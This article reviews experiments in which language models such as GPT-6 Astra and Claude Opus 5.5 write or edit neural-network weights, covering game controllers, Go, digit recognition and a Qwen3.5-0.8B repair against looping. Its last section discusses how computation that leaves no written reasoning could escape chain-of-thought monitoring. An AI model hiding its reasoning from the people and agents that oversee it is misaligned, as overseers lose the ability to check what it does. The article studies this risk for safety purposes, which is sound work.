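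The path also has to choose between reverse and forward. Kundu gave a similar problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using a standard test called MountainCar. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right, but its engine is weaker than gravity, so it must swing back and forth to build up momentum. Kundu's trained controller always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude's edits turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of travel:

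s = tanh(1000 × v)

Here v is the car's velocity, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A velocity of 0.01 gives tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1, and a velocity of −0.01 gives almost exactly −1. The rest of the edit adds a large multiple of s to the score for pushing right and subtracts it from the score for pushing left, so the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving. All five of Claude's attempts raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9%.

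Kundu describes these edits as "grafted controllers, not repairs". In nine of ten attempts on two tasks, Claude switched off the trained units and replaced them with a textbook controller. On the second task, landing a spacecraft, it rebuilt the simulator's hand-written controller from memory. The best edit landed between the flags 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the original controller.

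The success rate, which comes from one edit on one task, shows that the car now clears the strip but doesn't measure how much of the trained network Astra understood. Astra's repair kept that network for the second half of the drive, so Astra presumably had to find units the network didn't need. But a path that overrides every trained score before the ramp and adds nothing after it would work without any knowledge of how the network drives.

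### Three games without a trial run

In the fifth experiment, Astra received a network whose weights were all zero, along with the rules and source code of a game from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It had to supply the weights in one reply and could not play the game. Each network has 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and six possible actions, which makes 20,486 weights.

The team played 1,000 games with each network and compared the average scores with those of PPO networks of the same shape. Goworek and colleagues later repeated the experiment several times per game. The last column gives their averages for Astra:

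| Game | Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 456.9 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 25.5 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 | 66.2 |

Astra's networks beat PPO on all three games when PPO had trained for 100 million steps, but only on Breakout when it had trained for 500 million. The repeats support the Breakout and Asterix results. The Seaquest score fell by half in the repeats, so the first network's score may have been luck.

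The margin on Breakout is probably so large partly because the baseline was weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a well-tuned PPO network scored about 679 on MinAtar Breakout, more than Astra's network, although the two studies may count points differently.

To check whether Astra was recalling a Breakout network from its training data, they also asked it for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's new networks averaged 515 on both. Its network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 on one and 0.0 on the other, so Astra must have worked from the code it was given for each version.

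### How a rule becomes weights

Astra's plan for Breakout was to work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there. For example, take a 5-by-5 board with rows and columns numbered from zero and the paddle in row 4. The ball moves diagonally, one square at a time, and bounces off the side walls. It was in row 0, column 1 one step ago and is now in row 1, column 2, so it is moving right. It will pass through columns 3 and 4, bounce, and land in column 3. The paddle is in column 1, so it should move right.

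Each input is 1 if a certain object is on a certain square and 0 if it isn't. Whoever writes the weights can therefore calculate the landing column for every square in advance and store it in the weight for that square. One hidden unit, A, can measure how far the paddle has to move right to meet a ball that is moving right:

- The weight for a ball in row 1, column 2 is 103: the landing column, 3, plus 50 times the ball's column.
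- The weight for a previous ball position in column 1 is −50: −50 times that column.
- The weight for a paddle in column 1 is −1.
- The bias is −50.

All the other inputs are zero, so the unit computes:

A = r(103 − 50 − 1 − 50) = r(2) = 2

The multiples of 50 switch the unit off when the ball is moving left. If the ball had come from column 3, the second weight would be −150, the sum would be −98, and A would be zero. Three more units of the same kind cover a paddle that is too far right and a ball that is moving left. The score for moving right is the sum of the two units that call for it, the score for moving left works the same way, and staying put has a fixed score of 0.5. As the ball falls, the paddle makes these moves:

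| Ball | Paddle | A | Left | Stay | Right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | Column 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Right |
| Row 2, column 3 | Column 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |
| Row 3, column 4 | Column 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Stay |

On the next step, the ball reaches row 4 in column 3, where the paddle is waiting.

Rules with thresholds also need switches. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of choosing an action if one quantity is at least 3 and another is at least 2. Two units make an exact switch for whether a whole number f is at least 3, because r(f − 2) − r(f − 3) is 0 when f is 2 or less and 1 when f is 3 or more. The rule uses four units for its two switches and one unit in the next layer for the "and".

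Astra's real Breakout network follows a similar plan. Goworek and colleagues found that only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and that it uses just 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of these track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land. The second layer, which moves the paddle, has incoming weights of up to 1,000, so its units are always either fully on or fully off. None of the weights involve the bricks, which a paddle that never misses will eventually clear.

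In PPO networks, by contrast, nearly all the weights are in use, typically with values around 0.08, and none is as large as 9. A single unit may contribute a little to many decisions. Astra's network is orderly enough to be turned back into a program. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights and the game's code to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, without letting either model run the network. Both wrote Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

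### A Go player with practice games

Go on a 9 by 9 board is harder to reduce to one rule. The network for the sixth experiment has 243 inputs, six hidden layers of 512 units, and 82 outputs, one for each of the 81 points and one for passing. Astra set its 1,480,274 weights with Python code. Depending on the condition, Astra had up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of 128 games.

Maier reports that Astra again designed a program first. It kept track of liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones; of groups in atari, which have one liberty left and can be captured on the next move; and of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Some of these patterns fit in a single unit. A stone in the corner has only two neighbouring points. If the opponent has a stone there and Astra's network has one on the first neighbouring point, a move on the second captures the corner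 stone, provided that point is empty:

capture = r(opponent in corner + own stone on first point − any stone on second point − 1)

This gives 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Long groups are harder because their liberties can be far apart and the network has to pass information along the stones from layer to layer.

The opponents were two small PPO networks and one of the same size as Astra's, which had trained on 20.5 million games. Astra's networks won these shares of their games:

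| Opponent | No forward passes | 50 forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| PPO network of the same size | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Without any practice, the written network was slightly better than the small networks and clearly worse than the large one. After practice games, it beat all three. Fifty batches come to 6,400 games, less than a thousandth as many as the large PPO network played. The comparison favors Astra somewhat, because PPO started with no knowledge of Go, while Astra could draw on what people have written about the game. None of the opponents was an established Go program, and all the networks played without looking ahead, so the win rates don't measure how strong Astra's player is by ordinary standards.

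Kundu got a similar result from Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a network without running a forward pass. The network won between 85% and 94% of its games against three PPO opponents, but those opponents were much weaker, and the largest had trained on 0.71 million games.

### Is it a program in disguise?

Maier's main objection is that in experiments 5 and 6, Astra designed an algorithm and translated it into weights, as a compiler turns source code into machine code. Maier calls this a genuine capability but denies that it shows any understanding of weights that come from training. The structure of the Breakout network supports this view, because Astra chose each unit's function itself, and a model can do that without being able to interpret a single trained unit. People had also built networks by hand long before Astra did.

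Kundu's results show that success depends heavily on having an algorithm to compile. Claude used a standard formula from control theory to write a network that balanced a pole on a cart perfectly, with only six of its 4,610 weights non-zero. It had no good formula for Acrobot, in which a controller has to swing up a two-part pendulum, and its networks did worse than a PPO network trained for only 100,000 steps.

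Maier also noticed that the MIT team never tested the obvious alternative, the same strategy in ordinary code. If a short program plays as well as the network, the score measures how good the strategy is, and putting it into weights adds nothing to it. Goworek and colleagues ran a version of this test by giving models the same prompt but asking for a Python program:

| Model | Breakout, program | Breakout, weights | Asterix, program | Asterix, weights |
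|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 580.2 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 78.7 | 31.1 | 300.8 | 14.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 695.7 | 456.9 | 127.0 | 66.2 |

Astra's programs beat its networks on both games. Each program score comes from a single attempt, but a larger study also found that programs did better. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) gave Astra and other models the source code of 20 new, unpublished games and asked them to play. The four strongest models' Python programs succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on unseen levels, while the best model's weights for a fixed network succeeded in 56%.

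The same table shows that Astra's advance over earlier models is in translating a strategy into a network. Claude Opus 5 already had a Breakout strategy worth 580 points in July, but its network scored 31. The translation requires keeping hundreds of interacting numbers consistent in a single reply, with no chance to test them. That is demanding programming, and it supports the MIT team's use of the word "write" better than their use of "read".

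There could still be reasons to prefer a network to a program. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which language models write the weights of a network that steers a real tractor, points out that adapting a trained network to a new machine normally means retraining it. A written network might also be a starting point for further training. Lehmann tried this with PPO, and the first update destroyed most of the network's ability to play. Random changes of the same size did as much damage. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights, and a network built from exact switches tolerates them poorly.

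### Handwritten digits

A better test of whether Astra can go beyond compiling is a task that nobody knows how to write as a short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. Astra had one reply and no access to the images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra had put some knowledge of what digits look like into the weights. But comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape reaches 96.7%.

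Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, tried the same kind of task with feedback, modeled on the Go experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small image network, without fitting, regression or searching for good values. After each of its 50 steps, it saw how the network did on 10,000 training images, including a table of which digits the network mistook for which. In three runs, the final networks scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images. Ordinary training with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, reaches about the same accuracy after 50 updates.

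In the best run, Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates for each digit, which gave 71%. It then added detectors for loops and corners and reached 83% by step 18. Toumbourou likens this to computer vision in the 1990s, when researchers designed such features by hand. Toumbourou also found something very similar in the Go network that Astra wrote.

The later gains came instead from measurements, which took up between 22 and 27 of Claude's 50 steps. If a network answers "1" whenever a certain detector responds and "0" otherwise, its table of mistakes shows how often that detector responds to each digit. If a loop detector responds to 90% of zeros and 10% of sevens, a sensible weight for favouring zero over seven when it responds is the logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. At step 31, Claude rebuilt the classifier from its measurements, and accuracy rose to 89%. By then, many of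 the weights depended on statistics from thousands of labelled images, which gradient descent also learns from.

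## How Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B

In experiment 8, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a finished language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra worked in a Python session with the weights loaded. It could run Qwen on problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH (the source of MATH-500), with a budget of 10, 25 or 50 forward passes. Each pass could process a whole batch of problems. The run with 50 passes gave by far the best result, and Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed that run's steps from the logs.

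Without gradients, Astra couldn't calculate which of the 800 million weights to change. Blind trial and error wouldn't have worked either, because fifty batches are enough to compare only a few dozen of the practically unlimited possible edits. Astra needed an idea of what was wrong with Qwen and where in the network to look for it.

Wang and colleagues report that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no fix. The people who wrote the prompt therefore deserve part of the credit for noticing the symptom, although Takehi and colleagues write that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights". Astra still had to confirm that looping was the main problem, find something inside the network that was associated with it, and devise a repair.

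### What a loop looks like

Astra began by reading Qwen's answers to practice problems and found that looping was indeed a serious problem. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page that replays the original and edited models side by side, shows a typical example in which the original model repeats "wait, let me verify…" until it runs out of tokens. In the MIT team's tests, 93.0% of the original model's answers to MATH-500 problems ended at the token limit.

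A loop is hard to leave because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, and a line that already appears five times is strong evidence that it will appear a sixth. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, probably make this worse.

Other small reasoning models also loop, though usually less. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) cites Liquid AI's finding that 22.9% of answers from the larger Qwen3.5-4B looped when the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

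### Finding the loop direction

To find what changes inside Qwen during a loop, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had one piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning. A pair might look like this (the wording is invented):

- productive: "The rectangle is 6 by 4, so its area is 24. Half of that is 12."
- looping: "The rectangle is 6 by 4, so its area is 24. Wait, let me check. The area is 24. Wait, let me check. The area is 24."

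Both texts are about the same rectangle, so when Astra subtracts Qwen's representation of one from its representation of the other, most of what Qwen represents about rectangles should cancel out and the repetition should remain.

Astra ran Qwen on all eight texts and recorded the residual stream at each token. It then subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and divided the difference by its length, which is the standard method for finding a direction. The result was the loop direction, u, which took Astra about 15 minutes to find.

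Like any direction found this way, u may also reflect accidental differences between the two sets of texts, and four pairs are a small sample. Only a test on Qwen's own answers could show whether u has much to do with real loops.

Astra found the direction by running Qwen on texts and comparing the activations, as a human researcher would, rather than by reading the weights. Honnibal argues more broadly that the Qwen result shows Astra can devise and carry out work that a human machine-learning engineer could do, and that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

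### Turning the columns around

Once Astra had a direction for Qwen to avoid, it edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 to make the avoidance permanent. Layers are numbered from zero, so these are the sixteenth and twentieth of Qwen's 24. Both are among the six layers that use full attention instead of Gated DeltaNet, which takes less compute.

The edit changed their output matrices, whose columns the MLP scales by its intermediate values and adds to the residual stream. A column w points partly along the loop direction, and the dot product u·w measures how much. If it is positive, the MLP pushes the stream towards looping whenever the matching intermediate value is positive. Astra replaced each column it wanted to edit with:

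new w = w − α(u·w)u

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Since u has a length of 1, the new column's component along u is:

u·w − α(u·w) = (1 − α)(u·w)

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and a column w = (3, −1). The column's component along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1. The edit subtracts α times u from it, with these results:

| α | Column after the edit | Component along u | Component at right angles to u |
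|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (1.8, −2.6) | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1.2, −3.4) | −2 | 3 |
| 6 | (−0.6, −5.8) | −5 | 3 |

At α = 1, the column no longer pushes the stream along u. At α = 6, a column that used to add a along u now adds −5a, so it pushes the stream away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. The last column of the table stays at 3 because the edit changes only the weight column's component along u.

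Astra's final edit used α = 6. Syed, who compared the published model with the original, describes the signal along u as flipped and amplified. Several accounts, including Franzen's, instead describe Astra as removing a direction from the weights, which fits α = 1, the value Astra tried first.

Syed's comparison also shows that the two layers don't share exactly the same direction. Ignoring the sign, the cosine between them is 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1. The sign doesn't affect the edit, because u appears twice in the formula and the two minus signs cancel.

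### Which columns and how hard

The formula left two questions open: which of the 3,584 columns in each layer to edit, and what α should be. Astra answered them by experiment, testing each candidate on a new batch of practice problems. Barry collected the scores:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| α = 1 on all 3,584 columns | 33% |
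| α = 2 on all 3,584 columns | 43% |
| α = 3 on all 3,584 columns | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| α = 6 on the top 64 columns in each layer | 55% |

The test with a random direction is the most informative of these. If almost any disturbance could help a model stuck in a loop, a random direction should have worked nearly as well as u, but it barely raised the score. So the eight short texts had captured something that matters in Qwen's real answers.

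The scores also kept rising after α = 1, the point at which the edit removes the two MLPs' push along u. This suggests that their push wasn't the only cause of Qwen's loops. Other layers can write along u too, and the stream already contains some of u by the time it reaches layer 15. Above α = 1, the edit reverses the two MLPs' push, so they can cancel part of the u that comes from elsewhere.

On a batch of 200 problems, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score about 3.5 points above or below that. The rise from 9% to 33% is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain part of the rise from 48% to 55%.

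For the last trial, Astra edited only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. The amount a column writes along u is its component along u multiplied by its intermediate value. A column with a component of 0.5 and an intermediate value of 0.1 writes 0.05, while one with a component of 0.2 and an intermediate value of 2 writes 0.4. The second contributes more to the loop despite its smaller component. Astra couldn't have chosen these columns from the weights alone, because the intermediate values exist only while Qwen is running.

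Editing fewer columns at a higher α can give the same push while leaving the rest of the MLP unchanged. The edit changes what a column writes along u by α times the original amount. If the top 64 columns account for half of what the MLP writes along u during a loop, editing them at α = 6 gives the same push as editing all 3,584 at α = 3. Some of the 3,520 unedited columns may have a negative component along u and already push Qwen away from loops. The formula would make that component positive, changing −0.2 to +1 at α = 6.

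The edited columns write along u both on looping text and on answers that finish. Syed found that they write 40% to 56% more on looping text, depending on the layer. The edit multiplies both amounts by −5, so it pushes against ordinary reasoning as well as loops, but harder against loops.

The effect on the residual stream is still large. On looping text, the cosine similarity between the stream and u fell from about 0.21 to 0.065 at layer 15, and from about 0.25 to 0.099 at layer 19. Later layers therefore receive less of the repetition signal from the stream.

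### The size of the edit

Each column has 1,024 weights, one for each number in the residual stream, so the final edit covers:

2 layers × 64 columns × 1,024 weights = 131,072 weights

That is 0.016% of 800 million weights, or 0.015% of the 873 million that Syed counts in the whole model, including parts outside the language model. Editing every column in both layers, as Astra did in its earlier trials, changes 7.3 million weights.

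Of the 131,072 weights, 130,188 differ between the published model and the original. The changes to the other 884 were presumably so small that they were lost in rounding, because the model stores each weight in a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits.

A few lines of Python can calculate all 131,072 weight values in the edit from the loop directions, a list of 128 columns and the number 6. Nobody chose the values one by one, so the edit is less intricate than the number of weights makes it sound.

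### Scores after the edit

The MIT team tested the original and edited models under the same conditions, with four answers to each MATH-500 problem. The software used a temperature of 0.6 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and it chose each token from at most the 20 highest-scoring candidates. Barry later tested both models again. The percentages are:

| Test | Original, MIT | Edited, MIT | Original, Barry | Edited, Barry |
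|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 7.0 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 | 14.1 | 68.2 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |

The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. For every three additional answers that finished, the model got about two more answers right.

Syed also ran the edited model, with two answers per problem, and 32.0% of answers reached the limit. Its MATH-500 score was 55.7% if any correct final answer counts, and 52.1% if the model also has to finish. Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also rebuilt the model from the logs and repeated the evaluation. The scores from these runs differ by several points, but the edited model solves about half the problems in each, so the improvement is not due to the MIT team's software or sampling.

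Syed's distinction also matters for the original model's score. Only 7.0% of its answers finished, yet it scored 7.9%. The MIT team must therefore have given credit for some answers that reached the limit, presumably because Qwen had already written a correct result before it started to loop. Syed lists the MIT scores under the more generous count. Nearly all cut-off answers were still wrong, and the effect on the overall comparison is small.

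Qwen's IFEval score roughly tripled even though Astra practised only on mathematical problems. If Qwen uses all its tokens reasoning about a request, it produces no proper response for the test to check. A repair that stops loops should therefore help with any request that triggers them, and the IFEval scores fit this explanation. They aren't evidence that the edit taught Qwen anything about following instructions.

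The edit made Qwen much less likely to get stuck, but about a third of its mathematics answers still ran into the limit.

### What the search cost

The 50-pass run took 158 conversational turns and 80 Python runs. Franzen gives the total time as 20.3 hours, of which Astra spent 4.7 waiting for a service outage to end. Astra settled on the final edit after about 10 hours.

Astra used 28 forward passes and about 8 of those 10 hours to choose the columns and strength. Barry, who later replaced this search with a short optimisation program, points out how little of the time Astra needed for the direction. Astra used its last 17 passes to retest the finished edit. That leaves at most five passes for everything else, including the first look at Qwen's failures and the recording of the eight texts.

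Repeating the tests was sensible because new batches give a fairer estimate. When someone tries many edits on different batches and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. But the repeats took a third of the budget and couldn't improve the edit.

Fifty passes can also require a lot of computation. A batch of 200 answers of 32,768 tokens each contains more than 6.5 million tokens, which Qwen has to produce step by step. Franzen notes that the MIT team hasn't shown that direct editing is faster or cheaper than conventional training.

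### The runs with 10 and 25 passes

The two smaller budgets gave much weaker results. With 25 passes, Astra's edit raised MATH-500 only from 7.9% to 14.1%. IFEval rose to 39.9%, below the 49.0% Astra reached with 10 passes.

There was only one run for each budget, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the budget. More passes clearly can help, since the search for columns and strength in the best run used 28 passes, more than the entire 25-pass budget. But the 25-pass edit did not beat the 10-pass edit on IFEval, so the number of passes is probably not all that matters. Astra may have had a better idea in some runs than in others.

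This makes the headline figure hard to generalise from. Later tests confirm that it is accurate for the one edited model, but a second run with 50 passes could have produced a result closer to 14% than to 48%. Anyone who wants to use the method needs to know how often it works, and we can't estimate that from three runs at three different budgets. A few more runs with 50 passes would have been more useful than the 10- and 25-pass runs, though each could have taken up to 20 hours.

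### A model that rarely loops

The team also gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, the small Google model from the sycophancy experiment. Gemma rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score started at 6.8%, slightly below Qwen's, and none of Astra's edits raised it above 7.7%. That is a gain of four or five problems out of 500, too small to count as a real improvement.

Barry reports that, based on the two models, Takehi and colleagues think editing the weights could remove an obstacle that was hiding an ability, but couldn't add an ability the model didn't have. Syed quotes them as writing that the Qwen edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". Syed's own tests support this, since the unedited Qwen scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking mode off.

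Maier calls the Gemma run a fair negative control. It rules out the possibility that Astra had some general way of making small language models better at mathematics, because that should have worked on Gemma too. Both models started with similar scores, getting fewer than one problem in twelve right, but Qwen was failing to finish while Gemma was mostly finishing with wrong answers.

The comparison is less informative about why Astra failed. Gemma has about a third as many weights as Qwen, a different design and very little mathematical ability, so there may have been nothing for any small edit to bring out. A better test would use a model that seldom loops and already solves perhaps a third of the problems, because Astra could then try to strengthen partly developed skills. If Astra still made no progress, that would be much stronger evidence that this kind of editing can only remove obstacles.

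## Whether other models and simple methods can read weights too

The Qwen edit took 20 hours, but anyone can repeat the game-naming experiment in an afternoon because the MIT team released the prompts and the networks. On 3 November, the day after the post appeared, Goedecke tried it with three lines of code and Willison with a language model on a laptop. Their results bear on the claim by Takehi and colleagues that language models read weights better than "humans or conventional algorithms" would.

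### A heatmap in three lines of code

Goedecke's code reduces the 16,000 weights of a game network's first layer to 500 numbers, one for each channel of each square. The first line loads the network and the second picks out the table of weights. The third line does three things:

1. It arranges the weights by row, column, channel and hidden unit.
2. It moves the channel to the front, which gives five separate maps of the board.
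3. For each square on each map, it calculates the norm of the 32 weights that connect that input to the hidden units.

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares:

n = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

With only four hidden units, the input for one square might have the weights 3, −1, 1 and −5. Their squares add up to 36, so the norm is 6. The average would be −0.5, because the positive and negative weights partly cancel. For a square that the agent never enters, the weights might be 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which gives a norm of 0.2. The first square is bright on the heatmap and the second is dark.

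The squared weights add up to the same total in any order, so the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. But the sum also loses the signs of the weights and which unit each weight belongs to. A map can show that the network responds to a ball in a certain position, but not whether it then moves the paddle left or right. Astra's answers had a similar gap on the games that Goworek and colleagues invented.

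Goedecke thinks that anyone who saw the maps without their titles could immediately name at least three of the four games. In Breakout, the agent's bright squares form a horizontal line at the bottom, and in Pac-Man, the moving objects trace out the maze. A Hacker News reader disagreed that the maps are obvious. Goedecke replied that the reader probably didn't know what toy reinforcement learning games look like or which ones researchers tend to choose.

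That reply is a concession that the maps are obvious only to someone who already has a short list of games in mind. Goedecke also knew the answers before looking, and expecting Pac-Man makes it easier to see a maze. Showing the untitled maps to a few people who hadn't read the MIT post would settle whether the games are recognizable without that knowledge.

The code is a conventional algorithm that automates most of the process of reading these networks, though someone still has to look at the picture and name the game. But Astra had no computer to run it on. Goedecke describes Astra's feat as "superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research". When another reader complained that this was too grudging, Goedecke replied that the result was very impressive, but no more surprising than what current models can do in mathematics.

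### The same prompts on a laptop

Willison gave the released prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, a general-purpose model with 27 billion weights that runs on a laptop. He considers it close to the leading proprietary models of 2025. His copy was compressed, since the file is 17 GB, or about five bits per weight. He also tried the Breakout prompt on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through an online service.

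| Game | Model | Correct? | Time | Reasoning tokens | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Qwen 3.8 27B | Yes | 46 min | 43,506 | 72% |
| Pong | Qwen 3.8 27B | Yes | 65 min | – | 75% |
| Breakout | Qwen 3.8 27B | Yes | 52 min | – | 88% |
| Freeway | Qwen 3.8 27B | Still running when Willison published | – | – | – |
| Breakout | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 10 min | 19,493 | – |

Some older or smaller models can therefore also name these games from their weights. They needed no special training to do it, whereas Kabra and colleagues had to train a model to read networks of about 2,000 weights. Their task was harder in another way, because it required the network's exact output, and knowing roughly where the large weights are doesn't help with that.

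Qwen's reasoning was also much too short to contain Goedecke's full calculation. At ten tokens per weight, squaring and adding the agent channel's 3,200 weights in writing would take about 32,000 tokens, and all five channels would take 160,000. Qwen must have judged the size of most weights without writing anything down.

The reasoning that Qwen did write supports this. Willison found it "almost incomprehensible", but one published fragment shows Qwen looking for large weights in channel 0, the agent channel, near row 8 and columns 7 and 8. It then mentions "line436 input435". In the input numbering, 435 = 5 × (10 × 8 + 7) + 0, which is the agent channel for row 8, column 7, so Qwen had the right square. The fragment also suggests that the prompt puts each input's 32 weights on a separate line, so a model can map the board by noticing which lines contain large numbers.

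### What three correct answers can show

One run per game shows that Qwen can do the task, but not how reliably. A model that could name only 37% of such networks would still get all three right one time in 20. Qwen's confidence averaged 78%, which is a plausible estimate of its accuracy, but three answers are too few to confirm it.

Qwen can't plausibly have got all three right by guessing from the wording alone. The prompts differ only in the weights, so if Qwen had ignored these, its chance of answering "Pong" would have been the same every time, and so would its chances of answering "Breakout" and "Pac-Man". These three chances can't add up to more than 1, so the probability of giving each answer to the right prompt is highest when they are all one third:

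1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

That is at most about 4%, and less if Qwen sometimes thought of other games. The same reasoning gives at most 1/256 for Astra's four correct answers.

But the labels and the fame of the games must have made the task easier for Qwen, as they did for Astra. Parts of Qwen's descriptions look as if it recognised the game and filled in the rest from memory. It left open whether missing the ball in Breakout ends the game or only loses points, and whether the reward in Pong comes from hitting the ball or from scoring. Someone who knew these games but hadn't found their rules in the weights would be vague about the same details.

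Qwen also gave more specific details, placing the Pong paddle on the right and describing wall blocks in the centre and corners of the Pac-Man maze. These details vary between versions of each game, so if they are correct, Qwen probably got them from the weights.

Freeway would have been the most informative of the four. Willison expected Qwen to do worse on it because it is less of a classic, so Qwen would be less likely to guess the name from a vague impression of the board. Removing the channel labels would also be a good test, as would the controls that Goworek and colleagues used on Astra, which were shuffled weights and invented games.

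All of this concerns very small networks. Honnibal points out that Astra, too, read raw weights without tools only in small networks. The heatmap also requires inputs that correspond to squares on a board. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such layout, so neither Goedecke's code nor Qwen's search for bright squares would reveal much about it.

### A playing card as a list of numbers

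Astra read the game networks without being able to run code, so it must have arranged thousands of numbers into a grid by itself. Eam and Skye wanted to know how good it is at this kind of task, and on 13 November they published the test in which Astra recognised a playing card from a plain list of colour values.

Language models normally receive pictures through an encoder, a part of the model that turns a picture into vectors of the same kind as those for text tokens. Eam and Skye bypassed the encoder by writing the red, green and blue values of each pixel to a text file. They asked Astra what the file was and never mentioned a card. Astra first recognised the numbers as image data. When they asked what the image might show, it described a white background, a grey border with rounded corners, black markings in the corners, and a colourful picture repeated upside down in the lower half.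 It was more confident that this was a playing card than that it was the jack of spades.

The file didn't include the width of the picture, but the numbers themselves contain clues to it. Take a white picture, four pixels wide and three high, with a black vertical line in the second column. With 1 for white and 0 for black, the list is:

1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1

The zeros are four places apart, so the rows are probably four pixels wide. Here is how the list looks at two different widths:

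| | Width 4 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| Row 4 | – | 0 1 1 |

The zeros line up when the width is right and drift sideways when it is wrong. A playing card's border produces the same kind of regularity, because its left and right edges recur in every row.

Astra may not have needed the width for everything it described. A jack looks the same upside down, and turning a picture upside down reverses the order of its pixels, so the list of pixels is the same forwards and backwards whatever the width is. Few familiar pictures have this property, so the symmetry, the white background and the red, blue and yellow areas would already suggest a court card. They would not be enough to identify the jack of spades. The black corner markings narrow the options to six court cards, so a guess among those would be right one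 time in six.

The second version, 94 pixels wide, ruled out a lucky guess of 100 but may have contained a different clue. Eam and Skye used a bitmap format that pads each row to a multiple of four bytes. A row of 94 pixels takes 282 bytes, so the file adds two more, normally zeros. If Eam and Skye copied the bytes straight from the file, a pair of zeros marked the end of every row, which is easy to spot against a white background, where every value is 255. A row of 100 pixels takes 300 bytes and needs no padding. Repeating the test with a width of 92 or 96 pixels, which also needs no padding, would rule out both shortcuts.

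Even with these clues, Astra had to find a pattern spread over tens of thousands of numbers and connect it with something it knew. Eam and Skye think this ability may help explain the MIT results. A game network's first layer is also a flat list in which several channels alternate, and the prompt explained its layout. The same explanation works for the shape-drawing networks, but not for the copying heads or the Qwen edit, where Astra did the calculations in Python.

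### Computation that leaves no text

Eam and Skye are mainly concerned about safety. If Astra can work out the layout of an image within its forward passes, it can presumably do other substantial calculations there, and people can't read them. Many safety measures depend on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one AI agent check another by reviewing its actions and this reasoning text. If a calculation never appears in the text, the reviewing agent can only look for signs of it in the actions.

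The playing card is only indirect evidence for this concern, because a model told not to use tools can still reason in writing. Astra could have worked out the card's width in a chain of thought hidden from the user. A more direct test is to have the model answer without any chain of thought.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks, 31 of which allow only a single forward pass. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Astra's horizon without written reasoning is in line with AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, which covers only mathematics. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra was about three years ahead of their forecast.

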